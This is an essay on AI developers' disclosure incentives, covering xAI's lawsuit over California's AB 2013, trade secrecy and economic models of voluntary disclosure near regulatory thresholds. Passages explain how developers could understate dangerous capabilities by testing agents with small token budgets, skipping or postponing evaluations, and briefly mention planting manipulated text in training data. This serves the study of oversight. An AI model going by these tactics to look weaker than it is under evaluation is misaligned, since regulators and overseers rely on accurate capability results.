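xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made the most detailed public case for secrecy. It is suing California over AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data used to train any generative AI system they have offered to Californians since 2022. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, any cleaning of the data, and whether it contains copyrighted material. The law has no company-size threshold (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*), and a developer can't avoid it by training a smaller model.

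These topics overlap with capability information. A rival could estimate the training compute if it knew the exact number of training tokens and could guess the number of active parameters. The law partly addresses this by accepting ranges for datasets that keep changing.

In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI asked a federal court to suspend the law while the case continued. It claimed trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them. It said competitors would acquire any sources they lacked, use the sizes to see where their own collections were thin, and learn from the cleaning methods which data xAI thinks most useful. For a legal model, it said, many developers might use the courts' own websites, but one that also found less obvious collections of legal documents could gain an edge.

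xAI also argued that the public would gain little, because consumers care how a model performs and only competitors have the expertise to use the dataset details. If that is right, AB 2013 imposes the proprietary cost without producing the better-informed customers who might reward a developer for bearing it.

Trade secrecy matters more to AI companies than to most other companies. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that it is often their only legal protection. Model weights, the numbers that training produces, lack the human authorship that copyright requires, and patents don't cover abstract ideas such as a new architecture. Much of the progress comes from better data selection and know-how that no patent would describe. Unlike a patented invention, a trade secret loses its legal protection once the company publishes it. Musser adds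 that even limited disclosure can help outsiders, for instance by showing an attacker where to plant manipulated text that a developer will later collect.

xAI's main constitutional claim is based on that loss of property. The US Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets are property, and the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking property for public use without compensation. xAI also argues that the law compels it to speak and is too vague.

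So far the argument has not persuaded a court. District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but xAI had described the industry rather than itself. It had not alleged that its datasets were unique or differed meaningfully in size from its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech, but that was not enough for an injunction.

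A company might understandably avoid specifics in a public filing, since they would reveal the secret. But courts can keep such details confidential. xAI itself cited a protective order in another case over AI training data as evidence that the information is valuable.

Popular AI reports that the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later. The duty to publish remains in force, and the district court has paused the underlying case. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes legal experts' fear that a broad ruling could undo other disclosure laws, including those unrelated to training data.

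### Why trade-secret claims grow

Outsiders can't easily check how much a disclosure would harm a developer, so "our rivals would use it" is a convenient explanation for a company with other reasons to stay silent. One such reason is fear of copyright lawsuits. An illustrator may learn from an AB 2013 summary which dataset to search for her drawings and when the developer collected it, and the developer may prefer that she didn't know. It could honestly call its sources a trade secret even if it was mainly worried about lawsuits.

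In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, Hattingh (2025) argues that companies have claimed more and more information as secret when governments pressed them to publish it. Fracking companies have claimed secrecy for their chemicals, cigarette makers for their ingredients, listed companies for the diversity of their workforces, and makers of sentencing software for their algorithms. Almost any information qualifies as a trade secret if a company keeps it secret and the secrecy has commercial value. Hattingh thinks that even the fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability could qualify, in which case a trade-secret exemption could cover the facts a regulator most needs.

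Usually nobody tests a trade secret claim until it reaches court, and until then the company has good reason to treat a doubtful secret as a real one. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both exempt trade secrets from publication. When these were still bills, Hattingh warned that the exemption could also strengthen future claims, because courts ask whether a company had reasonable grounds to expect secrecy, and the exemption provides those grounds.

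The behaviour of xAI's competitors is some evidence against its case. Hattingh (2026) notes in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries under AB 2013, and that a developer can say it filters its data without revealing the filter. xAI posted its own limited summary the day after it sued, and told the court that this summary revealed no secrets. It objects to the further detail that California might demand. The dispute is therefore little evidence of whether a high-level summary would harm a developer commercially, though a detailed one quite plausibly would. The detail might still matter to the public. According to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, outsiders can't tell without it whether a developer removed material that would help someone make a biological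 or chemical weapon.

### What companies hide from their competitors

Accounting researchers can test the explanation by comparing companies that face more competition with those that face less, and seeing which withhold more information. This is a better test than asking companies for their reasons.

Verrecchia and Joseph Weber did this in *Redacted Disclosure* (2006). Listed American companies must file their important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but at the time they could ask its permission to redact details whose publication would harm them competitively. Companies in more competitive industries were more likely to redact. Their shares were also harder to trade when they did, with wider gaps between buying and selling prices and lower turnover. Investors seem to have worried that someone else knew the redacted details. This fits the model, in which a silent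 firm accepts worse treatment from investors to keep something from its rivals. However, companies that redact may differ from the rest in other ways that make their shares harder to trade.

Research on customer disclosures found a similar result. American companies must report when a single customer brings in at least 10 per cent of revenue, but many leave out the customer's name, which a competitor could use to try to win that customer over. Jesse Ellis, Edward Fee and Shawn Thomas examined these disclosures from 1976 to 2006 in *Proprietary Costs and the Disclosure of Information About Customers* (2012). They found that companies with higher proprietary costs revealed less about their large customers, and the result held across a range of checks.

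Neither study can fully separate the fear of rivals from other differences between industries. The health plans Jin studied also disclosed less in more competitive markets, but for a reason unrelated to copying.

Stephen Glaeser came closer to isolating the cause in *The Effects of Proprietary Information on Corporate Disclosure and Transparency* (2018). American states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which strengthened the protection of trade secrets, in different years, so Glaeser could compare companies whose state had just adopted it with companies elsewhere at the same time. He also measured how much companies relied on secrecy, using statements in their annual reports and later lawsuits. Companies that came to rely more on trade secrets disclosed less proprietary information. They partly made up for this by volunteering more information of other kinds, but became less transparent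 overall.

An AI developer might behave the same way, publishing a longer model card while saying less about data and compute. The card's length could then be a poor guide to the developer's openness, so we would have to look at what it contains. Glaeser's result also suggests that legal protection for secrets leads companies to disclose less about them. A company has more to lose by publishing its secrets when the law protects them better.

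### Protecting the firm or its managers

In Verrecchia's model, the manager conceals information that rivals could use against the firm. Managers may also conceal information from shareholders, who could use it against them. Philip Berger and Rebecca Hann tried to distinguish these motives in *Segment Profitability and the Proprietary and Agency Costs of Disclosure* (2007).

Berger and Hann used a change in American accounting rules in the late 1990s. The old rules gave companies a lot of freedom to combine their lines of business when they reported profits. The new rules made them report the divisions that managers used to run the company, and companies restated earlier figures on the new basis. By comparing the two versions, Berger and Hann could see which divisions a company had been hiding. The hidden divisions should have been unusually profitable if managers feared rivals, because high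 profits attract competition, and should have done unusually badly if managers feared their own shareholders.

The evidence was consistent that companies hide failures, but mixed on whether they hide successes. So a company that gives competitors as its reason for silence may be sparing its managers awkward questions. The same test for AI would be to check what later emerges about models whose details a developer withheld. If a model turned out to be strong for its compute, that would support the competitive explanation. Disappointing results from an expensive training run would suggest that the developer was hiding them from investors, who might have questioned the spending.

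### What rivalry predicts near a regulatory line

If developers stay silent because of rivals, they should disclose less where competition is stronger, and disclosure should not change at a regulatory line. A competitor learns about as much from a figure of 9.9×10^24 FLOP, just below the European threshold, as from one of 1.01×10^25, just above it. So if 30 per cent of developers publish the compute of models just below the threshold, about 30 per cent should also publish it for models just above. If the unraveling argument applies to a regulator, there should instead be many published figures just below the line and few above it. A fall from 30 per cent to 10 per cent at the line would be hard to explain by competition.

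Models trained with more compute tend to be nearer the frontier, where rivals are most eager to learn from disclosures, so rivalry alone could make disclosure decline gradually as compute rises. Only a sudden change at 10^25 FLOP would count against the rivalry explanation.

If rivals are the reason for silence, developers should also guard a training recipe more closely than a safety incident, because competitors can usually copy nothing from an incident. They should object less to filing either one confidentially with a regulator than to publishing it. They should also disclose sometimes, because the reward from customers or investors can exceed c. Some developers said in 2026 that a disclosure was worth its competitive cost.

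If competition keeps developers quiet, they should also be growing more open about models just above 10^25 FLOP. In 2023 few models, if any, had used more than that, and the compute of one that had would have interested every competitor. Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to pass that mark, so rivals now learn much less from a figure just above it.

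## The case that outsiders cannot tell what a developer knows

A developer that publishes nothing about whether its model can help with cyberattacks may have a worrying test result, or it may never have run the test. If outsiders can't tell which, a developer with a worrying result can pass for one that never ran the test. This could keep developers silent even if rivals had nothing to gain from the information and everyone interpreted silence correctly. The unraveling argument depends on the audience knowing that the firm has the information. Economists call the situation where the audience doesn't know this an *uncertain information endowment*.

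### Hiding among firms that don't know

Managers are often reluctant to release earnings forecasts, even when a forecast would move the share price without affecting the firm's later earnings. Proprietary costs can't explain this reluctance. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) examines it using a model in which investors don't know whether a silent manager has any information to disclose. Jung and Kwon's *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) develops the model and shows that it has only one disclosure cutoff.

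As before, suppose a firm's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The firm knows its value with probability p. If it knows, it can prove the value at no cost or stay silent, but it can't lie. If it doesn't know, it can't prove its ignorance. Investors pay what they expect the firm to be worth.

Suppose informed firms below a cutoff t stay silent. A share 1 − p of all firms are silent because they know nothing, and these are worth 1/2 on average. A further share pt are silent because they know they are below the cutoff, and these are worth t/2 on average. Investors can't separate the two groups, so they pay the average for any silent firm:

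price of a silent firm = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

A firm exactly at the cutoff does equally well either way, so this price must equal t. Multiplying out gives

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0,

and the positive solution is

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

With p = 0.75, the square root is 0.5 and the cutoff is 1/3. Out of 600 firms, 450 know their value. The 150 of those worth less than 1/3 stay silent, as do the 150 firms that don't know their value. The firms hiding their value are worth 1/6 on average and the uninformed ones 1/2, so investors pay 1/3 for a silent firm. A firm that knows it is worth 0.2 therefore gains 0.13 by staying silent.

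If outsiders are surer that a firm is informed, with p = 0.96, only 24 of the 600 firms are ignorant, too few to keep the price of a silent firm at 1/3. As the price falls, firms just below the old cutoff do better by disclosing, which lowers the average value of the firms still silent and leads more of them to disclose. This unraveling again stops short of full disclosure, at a cutoff of 1/6, because the ignorant firms keep the silent group's average value above that of its worst members. The 96 informed firms below the cutoff stay silent.

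| Chance that a firm knows its value (p) | Cutoff (t) | Share of firms that are silent | Share of silent firms that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.44 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.96 | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

As p rises, silence becomes rarer but also more suspicious. Only when p reaches 1 does every firm disclose, as in Grossman's model.

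The main results don't depend on values being evenly spread. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith proves that the cutoff is always below the average value and falls as outsiders become more confident that the firm is informed. Smith thinks the model suits drug companies, whose trials produce verifiable results at times outsiders can't predict. It suits earnings forecasts less well, because a firm almost always has some useful information about its earnings.

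Outsiders can assume that a developer knows how much compute it used in training, much as investors assume that a company knows its earnings. Capability evaluations are more like drug trials, because outsiders may not know whether a developer has run them. Regulators welcome evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so developers with reassuring results will probably publish them, while those with the most alarming results will probably stay silent.

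### Estimating how often silence hides something

Researchers can also use the model to estimate concealment they can't observe. In the example above, the share of silent firms is √(1 − p). If half of all firms are silent, an outsider can work out that p is 0.75 and that half of the silent firms are hiding something. *Estimating Disclosure Models* (Marinovic, 2020) does the same for normally distributed values.

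A company that issued a forecast last year is likely to issue one this year too, so real companies don't fit this simple version well. In *How often do managers withhold information?*, Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic (2020) allowed for this by making a manager who is informed one year more likely to be informed the next, and fitted the model to companies' annual earnings forecasts. They estimated that managers face an obstacle to disclosure, such as having no information, 35 per cent of the time. They also estimated that informed managers withheld what they knew 17 per cent of the time, and that silent managers had information 24 per cent of the time.

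These figures are consistent with each other. Out of 1,000 annual decisions, about 350 managers could not have disclosed anything, and about 110 of the other 650 chose not to. Of the roughly 460 who stayed silent, 110, or 24 per cent, were hiding something.

But the result depends heavily on the model. If 46 per cent of firms were silent in the simple example above, we would conclude that 54 per cent of the silent firms were hiding something, more than twice the estimate of Bertomeu and colleagues. Smith also points out that managers disclose bad news more often than these models predict, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for candour. AI has too few developers and releases for a similar estimate, but the figures at least suggest that a lot of corporate silence is innocent.

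A developer that publishes a biological weapons evaluation for one model shows that it has the staff and tools to run one, so people will be more suspicious if it publishes nothing about the next model. In the version of the disclosure model that Marinovic describes, a manager may withhold information partly to keep investors thinking that he is often uninformed. A developer might likewise avoid publishing its first result from a kind of test, even a good result, because people would then expect one every time.

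### Choosing not to know

Under the assumptions so far, chance determines whether a firm is informed. But a developer chooses which tests to run, and its choice depends on what it must do with the results.

Suppose every firm in the example starts out not knowing its value and decides whether to pay for a test that reveals it. The test costs 0.1 for three quarters of firms and 0.6 for the rest.

If disclosure is voluntary, a firm that doesn't test gets the price of a silent firm, 1/3. A firm that tests gets its true value if that is above 1/3, and otherwise stays silent and gets 1/3. Before the cost of the test, a firm that tests gets 5/9 on average, or about 0.56. This is about 0.22 more than it would get without testing, so the firms that can test for 0.1 do so and the others don't. As a result, p = 0.75 and half of all firms publish their value.

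Now suppose a law requires firms to publish whatever they know, and the authorities can catch any that don't. Investors can conclude that a silent firm doesn't know its own value, so they pay 0.5 for it. A firm that tests gets the value it finds, which is also 0.5 on average, but it has to pay for the test. So no firm tests, and investors, who knew the value of half the firms before the law, no longer know the value of any.

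The duty to disclose discourages testing in two ways. Firms can no longer hide a bad result, and they can skip testing without raising the suspicion that they might be hiding one. In the example, firms even prefer mandatory disclosure, because all of them get 0.5. Under voluntary disclosure, firms with cheap tests get about 0.46 after costs and the others get 0.33.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, made this argument about firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products cause. In their model, fewer firms test under mandatory disclosure than under voluntary disclosure, though some still do because knowing a product's risk helps a firm set a better price. Either rule can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure produces more good news, which helps consumers find safer products, but it leaves them ignorant of the bad news.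 Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition for when voluntary disclosure is better.

For dangerous AI capabilities, alarming test results probably matter more to a regulator than reassuring ones. A regulator benefits from learning that a model can't help make a biological weapon, but it needs to know about the models that can. If developers test more under voluntary disclosure but disclose only the reassuring results, the extra testing is a weak argument for keeping disclosure voluntary, unless the developers act on the alarming results themselves.

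A duty to disclose can discourage testing even when tests are free. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) models this case. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers have no reason to believe that a silent seller is ignorant, so the seller does best to test and disclose. When disclosure is mandatory, buyers can believe that a silent seller hasn't tested. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the field, gives the example of a drug company that might study side effects less if it had to publish all its findings.

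More testing isn't always better. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much reason to investigate. Some information lets someone increase the value of a thing, while other information only tells one party early what it will be worth. Most evaluations for dangerous capabilities produce the first kind, because a developer that finds a problem can strengthen its safeguards or delay the release. Shavell concluded that sellers should have to disclose what they know, since they would then investigate about as much as they should.

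### If the developer already suspects

Shavell assumed that the buyer and seller know equally little before anyone investigates. But a developer has usually watched its model perform for months before it decides whether to run a formal test for dangerous abilities. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) studies this kind of situation through the example of a homeowner who suspects there is water under the house. She can hire a surveyor to find out, and a buyer who learns of the water can limit the damage.

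A house seller who must disclose a surveyor's findings might not hire one, hoping buyers will assume she has no particular reason to worry. The owners who most need a survey are then the least likely to get one, while owners of sound houses pay for unnecessary surveys to distinguish themselves from the worried owners. If disclosure is voluntary, more of the worried owners investigate, but they keep bad findings to themselves. The extra surveys are more useful if the owner can fix the problem before the sale, as a developer often can before a release.

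Bar-Gill and Porat also point out that a disclosure rule is voluntary only if the firm can avoid answering a direct question. If a buyer may ask whether the firm investigated and got bad news, and the law requires a truthful answer, disclosure is in effect mandatory. Providers of systemic-risk models in the EU are in roughly this position, since the AI Office can ask for their evaluation results. A provider that expects such a request may choose not to test, so that it has no bad results to report.

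### When a duty to disclose doesn't reduce testing

The argument fails under *strict liability*, where the firm must pay for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers who expect full compensation don't care how risky the product is, so the firm neither gains nor loses by staying silent, and it tests for its own benefit. Polinsky and Shavell found that mandatory and voluntary disclosure then have the same effect. Under a negligence rule, where the firm pays only if it was careless in making the product, the original result still holds. For AI, strict liability might not be enough, because a developer could go bankrupt long before paying for a catastrophe.

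A duty to disclose also does not discourage testing if the government can require the tests themselves. But it is hard to know which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. Similarly, a required list of AI evaluations could easily omit a test for a dangerous ability.

The result also depends on how people treat an untested product. In the example, a firm that hadn't tested got an average price. If a regulator or the developer itself treated an untested model as dangerous, the developer would gain nothing by not testing. Even without such a rule, people may become suspicious of untested models if they think the developers who avoid testing are the ones with something to fear.

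Finally, outsiders may be able to see whether a firm has tested. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor can't certify that a firm is ignorant, because the auditor can't find out everything the firm knows. The state has a better chance of finding out, since it can demand documents and take testimony under oath. If everyone could see which tests a firm had run, the firm couldn't hide a bad result without others noticing, and the unraveling argument would apply again.

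### Tests that developers skip or postpone

A developer that skips a test may have an innocent reason, such as a shortage of qualified staff. That explanation is harder to give if the developer's published framework commits it to, say, a biological weapons evaluation before every release. Readers then know that a result should exist, so p for that test is close to 1.

Secrecy can also lead to more testing. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) describes a result by the economist Emeric Henry, in which a researcher who works in private does extra research because the audience assumes it sees only the favorable part. A developer might run 40 tests to publish ten good results. It might also try a required test in private before running the official version. According to *When to Request Evidence?* (2026), a regulator that fixes its testing demands in advance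 leaves room for such behavior, and should instead make later demands depend on earlier results.

A developer can also release a model before finishing a dangerous capability evaluation and truthfully say that it has no result. This explanation becomes less believable over time. If outsiders think there is a 75 per cent chance that the developer has a result at release and a 96 per cent chance six months later, the cutoff below which it withholds a result falls from 1/3 to 1/6. Developers with moderately bad results would then publish them, though customers may already have been using the model for half a year. Those with the worst results would still say nothing.

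Delay works less well for a released model, because outsiders may run the test themselves and publish a result first.

### Tests with too small a budget

A developer can also run a test in a way that makes a model look weaker than it is. Many evaluations now measure AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, and the evaluator has to limit how much computation they can use, usually by setting a maximum number of tokens. An agent that runs out of tokens fails the task, even if it would have succeeded with more.

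*More compute, more capability*, a 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows how much a larger token budget can raise a model's measured capability. AISI ran the same models on the same tasks with different token budgets. It then estimated the longest cyber task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model could complete 80 per cent of the time. For the most capable models, this was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

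Suppose a developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards once a model can reliably do cyber tasks that take an expert eight hours. Suppose also that the model is well below that threshold with 2.5 million tokens per task and well above it with 50 million. The developer can run only the smaller test, publish an accurate result and never learn that the model has crossed the threshold. It would not have lied or withheld a result, and anyone who reran the test on the same budget would get about the same answer.

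Testing with a small token budget misses the most serious abilities first, because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. In AISI's suite of narrow cyber tests, agents solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only when the budget was 10 million tokens or more. One simulated network attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

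Progress also looks slower when token budgets are small. AISI had earlier estimated, using 2.5 million tokens per task, that the length of cyber tasks models could handle was doubling every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper with 50 million tokens. A developer that keeps the same budget will therefore understate newer models' capabilities by more, even if it chose that budget in good faith.

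More tokens don't always improve performance. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI found that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found a similar contrast within cybersecurity. Success on a set of hacking challenges rose with the budget, but scores on a test of defensive work did not reliably improve. Attack skills may therefore be among the abilities that small-budget tests underestimate most.

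Even the stated budget can mislead, because evaluators count tokens differently. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave agents 100 million tokens per task and counted every token in full, including reused text the agent had already processed. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) set a limit of 5 million, but counted reused text at a tenth of the rate for new input and the agent's output at twice the new-input rate. A run with 20 million tokens of reused text, 1 million of new input and 1 million of output would count as 22 million tokens by the first method and, if a token of new input counts as one, 5 million by the second.

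A large budget doesn't guarantee a thorough test either, since the agent may stop early. In the two cases described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the agents finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. A reader therefore needs to know both how many tokens the agent was allowed and how many it used.

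AISI recommends publishing how a model's score changes as the test budget grows. If the score is still rising when the test stops, readers know that the model can do more. AISI says leading developers have begun to report results this way. It does not accuse developers of choosing small budgets to get low scores, and large budgets are expensive.

One sign of deliberate choice would be a developer using large token budgets to test the abilities its customers want and small ones to test the abilities regulators fear. Economists have some reason to expect such selection. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, found that sellers who choose their own tests are likely to prefer a simple pass-or-fail test. A developer that reports only that a model stayed below a danger threshold doesn't reveal how close the model came, or whether it would have crossed the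 threshold with ten times as many tokens.

### Where silence should be greatest

If this explanation is right, we should expect developers to say least when nobody can show that they ran a test. They would readily publish a released model's scores on well-known benchmarks, because everyone assumes they have those scores and outsiders can run the benchmarks themselves. They would say less about dangerous capability tests run entirely in-house, and least about models that only their own staff use. A developer that has announced that an outside group tested its model would usually publish the result, because it can no longer claim not to have one.

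Training compute should be the exception. A developer can't plausibly claim not to know how much it used, so this explanation gives no reason to withhold the figure on either side of a regulatory line. If developers keep their compute secret but publish many evaluation results, the reason would have to be competition or regulation.

The explanation also predicts that developers will be more open about dangerous capability tests just above the European line of 10^25 FLOP than just below it. A provider above the line must evaluate its model, so outsiders know that it should have results, while a provider just below can say that it never ran the tests. The tests that developers publish could still be the ones with the smallest budgets.

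## The case that the regulatory line itself makes silence pay

A developer may also stay silent because of the law itself. If a published figure shows that its model is over a regulatory line, the company takes on duties, scrutiny and a risk of fines that it might otherwise have avoided. Together, these make up the *regulatory cost of disclosure*. Competition or uncertainty could keep developers quiet even without AI laws, but this cost exists only where a government has drawn a line.

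### Looking weak in front of the government

Accounting researchers have long studied companies that want to look less profitable to governments. Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman proposed the *political cost hypothesis* in *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards* (1978). Politicians can cite high reported profits as evidence that a company exploits its customers, and use them to justify taxes, price controls or antitrust action. Large companies attract most of this attention, so their managers have the most to gain from accounting methods that lower reported profits.

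Watts and Zimmerman tested this on companies that lobbied over a 1974 proposal to adjust American company accounts for inflation. Among companies whose reported earnings the proposal would lower, the larger ones were more likely to support it. But large companies differ from small ones in many ways, and size is only a rough measure of how much a company fears politicians.

Jennifer Jones used a sharper test in *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations* (1991). American manufacturers can ask for tariffs or quotas if imports are seriously injuring their industry. The US International Trade Commission investigates, and low profits help show injury. Managers therefore know when low earnings would help them and who will read the accounts.

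Reported earnings differ from the cash a company takes in because of items called accruals, many of which depend on managers' judgement. A steelmaker that took in $100 million could decide this year, rather than next, that its customers will never pay $20 million of what they owe, and report $80 million. Jones studied 23 companies in five industries. She used each company's earlier years to estimate how its accruals normally moved with its sales and its plant and equipment, and then predicted its accruals for the investigation period. Actual accruals in the year of the investigation were significantly lower than predicted, which means the companies reported less profit than their circumstances seemed to explain.

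*The Effect of Antitrust Investigations on Discretionary Accruals* found that companies under antitrust investigation also had lower accruals while the investigation lasted, and that the accruals of matched companies outside the investigations did not change. Jones's companies could have had honest reasons to write off debts and unsold stock if imports had damaged them. That explanation is less convincing for the antitrust companies, which the government suspected of being too strong. They are also a closer parallel to an AI developer, because they were trying to avoid a burden, while Jones's companies were asking for help.

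Looking weak can hurt a company if investors are reading the same accounts. Godsell, Welker and Zhang, in *Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe*, studied companies that sought protection from cheap imports. Companies lowered their reported earnings less if they were raising equity or debt at the time. Private companies, which have no share price to protect, lowered theirs more, according to the Smith School of Business's *Telling a Tale for a Tariff*. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that is raising money should be more willing than usual to reveal that its model is over a regulatory line.

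Listed companies have to publish their earnings, so they can adjust the number but not withhold it. No law makes an AI developer publish its training compute, so it can leave the figure out, which is also safer than publishing a false one. The accounting evidence shows that companies respond to this kind of incentive, but we need a different theory to predict which developers would choose silence.

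### When investors and an opponent hear the same statement

Wagenhofer (1990), in *Voluntary disclosure with a strategic opponent*, modelled a firm whose disclosures reach both investors and an opponent, such as a competitor. If the opponent believes the firm's value is above some threshold, it acts against the firm, which then loses a fixed amount. A regulator fits the opponent's role well, with the regulatory line as the threshold and the legal duties as the loss.

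Disclosure is otherwise free in this model, and full disclosure is always an equilibrium. For some thresholds and costs there is another equilibrium, in which two separate groups stay silent: the worst firms, which don't want investors to know how bad they are, and firms just over the threshold, which want to avoid the opponent. The firms just over the threshold can hide only because the worst firms are silent too. Otherwise the opponent would know that every silent firm was over the threshold, and would act. The best firms disclose and accept the cost, because investors pay them enough to make up for it.

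*Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (Suijs, 1999) adds the fixed cost of disclosure from Verrecchia's model to a model with an opponent. Full disclosure is then never an equilibrium, however small the fixed cost, because some firms always gain too little from disclosing to justify paying it. The fixed cost also means that all firms can stay silent in equilibrium. For example, if values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the threshold is 55 and disclosure costs 10, no firm discloses when the opponent's action costs 40 or more. In Verrecchia's model, which has no opponent, the fixed cost would have to reach 50 before all firms stayed silent.

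Both models assume that a firm can prove what it says. A claim about training compute is often closer to cheap talk, but *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) showed that a second audience can make even cheap talk believable. Suppose a developer announces, without proof, that its model is over the regulatory line. If customers believe the announcement, a developer with a strong model gains 50, while one with a weak model gains only 20 because some customers soon notice the truth and leave. If the regulator believes it, either developer loses 36.

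If the developers spoke to each audience privately, both would tell customers that their models are strong and tell the regulator that their models are weak, so neither audience would learn anything. A public announcement that its model is strong leaves the developer with the strong model 14 better off but would leave the other developer 16 worse off, so only the first makes it and everyone can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this "mutual discipline". The opposite can also happen. A firm that would have been honest with one audience in private may tell it nothing useful in public because another audience is listening.

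In Gigler (1994), *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures*, a company sells shares while competing with a rival. It wants investors to expect strong demand for its product and the rival to expect weak demand, so that the rival produces less. As Raghunandan (2015) explains in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures (Gigler ’94)*, neither would believe a private message, because the company would always overstate demand to investors and understate it to the rival. A public message can be credible, because overstating demand to please investors would also encourage the rival to produce more. But the company gives only a range, never an exact figure, and the range is informative only when the company is raising neither too little nor too much money. When companies need more money, those with strong demand become more precise and those with weak demand become vaguer. An AI developer in this position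 might say only that it used "tens of thousands of chips".

The second audience matters most when a statement could change what it does. Newman and Sansing (1993), in *Disclosure Policies with Multiple Users*, studied an established firm that wants to inform its shareholders without attracting a new competitor. According to Rahman (2012), in *A Review of Firms' Voluntary Disclosure Decisions*, what the firm discloses depends on the cost of entering the market. If entry is so cheap that the competitor will come anyway, the firm has no reason to mislead anyone and tells the truth, as it does when entry is too expensive to be worthwhile. Between these extremes, a firm with a lot to lose from entry reports only a range.

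When everyone knows that a developer is far above or below 10^25 FLOP, the regulator's decision doesn't depend on what the developer publishes, but near that line a single published figure could determine the decision.

### An example with three outcomes

The numbers in this example are invented, but the structure is close to Suijs's. Developers' capability is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay for the capability they expect. A developer can prove its capability or say nothing. Proving it costs 8, including losses from any help the proof gives rivals. If the capability is 60 or more, disclosure also brings the developer under regulation, which costs another 36. The regulator acts only on what developers disclose.

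Let s be the amount buyers pay for the model of a silent developer. A developer with capability x keeps x − 8 if it discloses and is below the line, and x − 44 if it discloses and is over it. Silence pays more for two groups:

- below the line, developers with x < s + 8;
- over the line, developers from 60 up to s + 44.

Nobody over the line stays silent unless s is above 16, because a developer at exactly 60 keeps 16 by disclosing.

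In equilibrium, s must equal the average capability of the silent developers. If s is 16 or less, the silent developers range from 0 to s + 8, so

s = (s + 8)/2, which gives s = 8.

Only developers below 16 are then silent, as they would be if there were no regulation.

If s is above 16, some developers over the line are silent too. Out of 100 developers, s + 8 are silent below the line, with an average capability of (s + 8)/2. Another s − 16 are silent over the line, with an average of (s + 104)/2. The average for all of them must equal s:

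s = [(s + 8)²/2 + (s − 16)(s + 104)/2] / (2s − 8)

This simplifies to s² − 60s + 800 = 0, so s = 20 or s = 40. There are no equilibria at larger values of s.

| Value of a silent developer (s) | Who is silent | Share of all developers that are silent | Share of silent developers over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | below 16 | 16% | none |
| 20 | below 28, and from 60 to 64 | 32% | 12.5% |
| 40 | below 48, and from 60 to 84 | 72% | 33% |

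The *silent range* is the set of values for which staying silent pays more than disclosing. When s = 40, this range has a gap in the middle. A developer at 59 discloses and keeps 51, but one at 60 would keep only 16 after disclosing, so it stays silent and gets 40. The silence that regulation causes among the more capable developers therefore starts at the line and ends at 84, where buyers' extra payment for a proven model covers the costs of disclosure.

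Here a developer at 50 discloses and one at 80 doesn't, so buyers can't infer from silence that a model is poor. In Verrecchia's model they can, because any firm that discloses is better than any firm that doesn't.

Whether developers over the line stay silent depends on what everyone expects the others to do, since the costs are the same in all three equilibria. If buyers expect only the weakest developers to be silent, they pay 8 for a silent developer's model, so a developer at 70 does better by disclosing and keeping 26. If buyers expect many strong developers to be silent, they pay 40, so the same developer stays silent.

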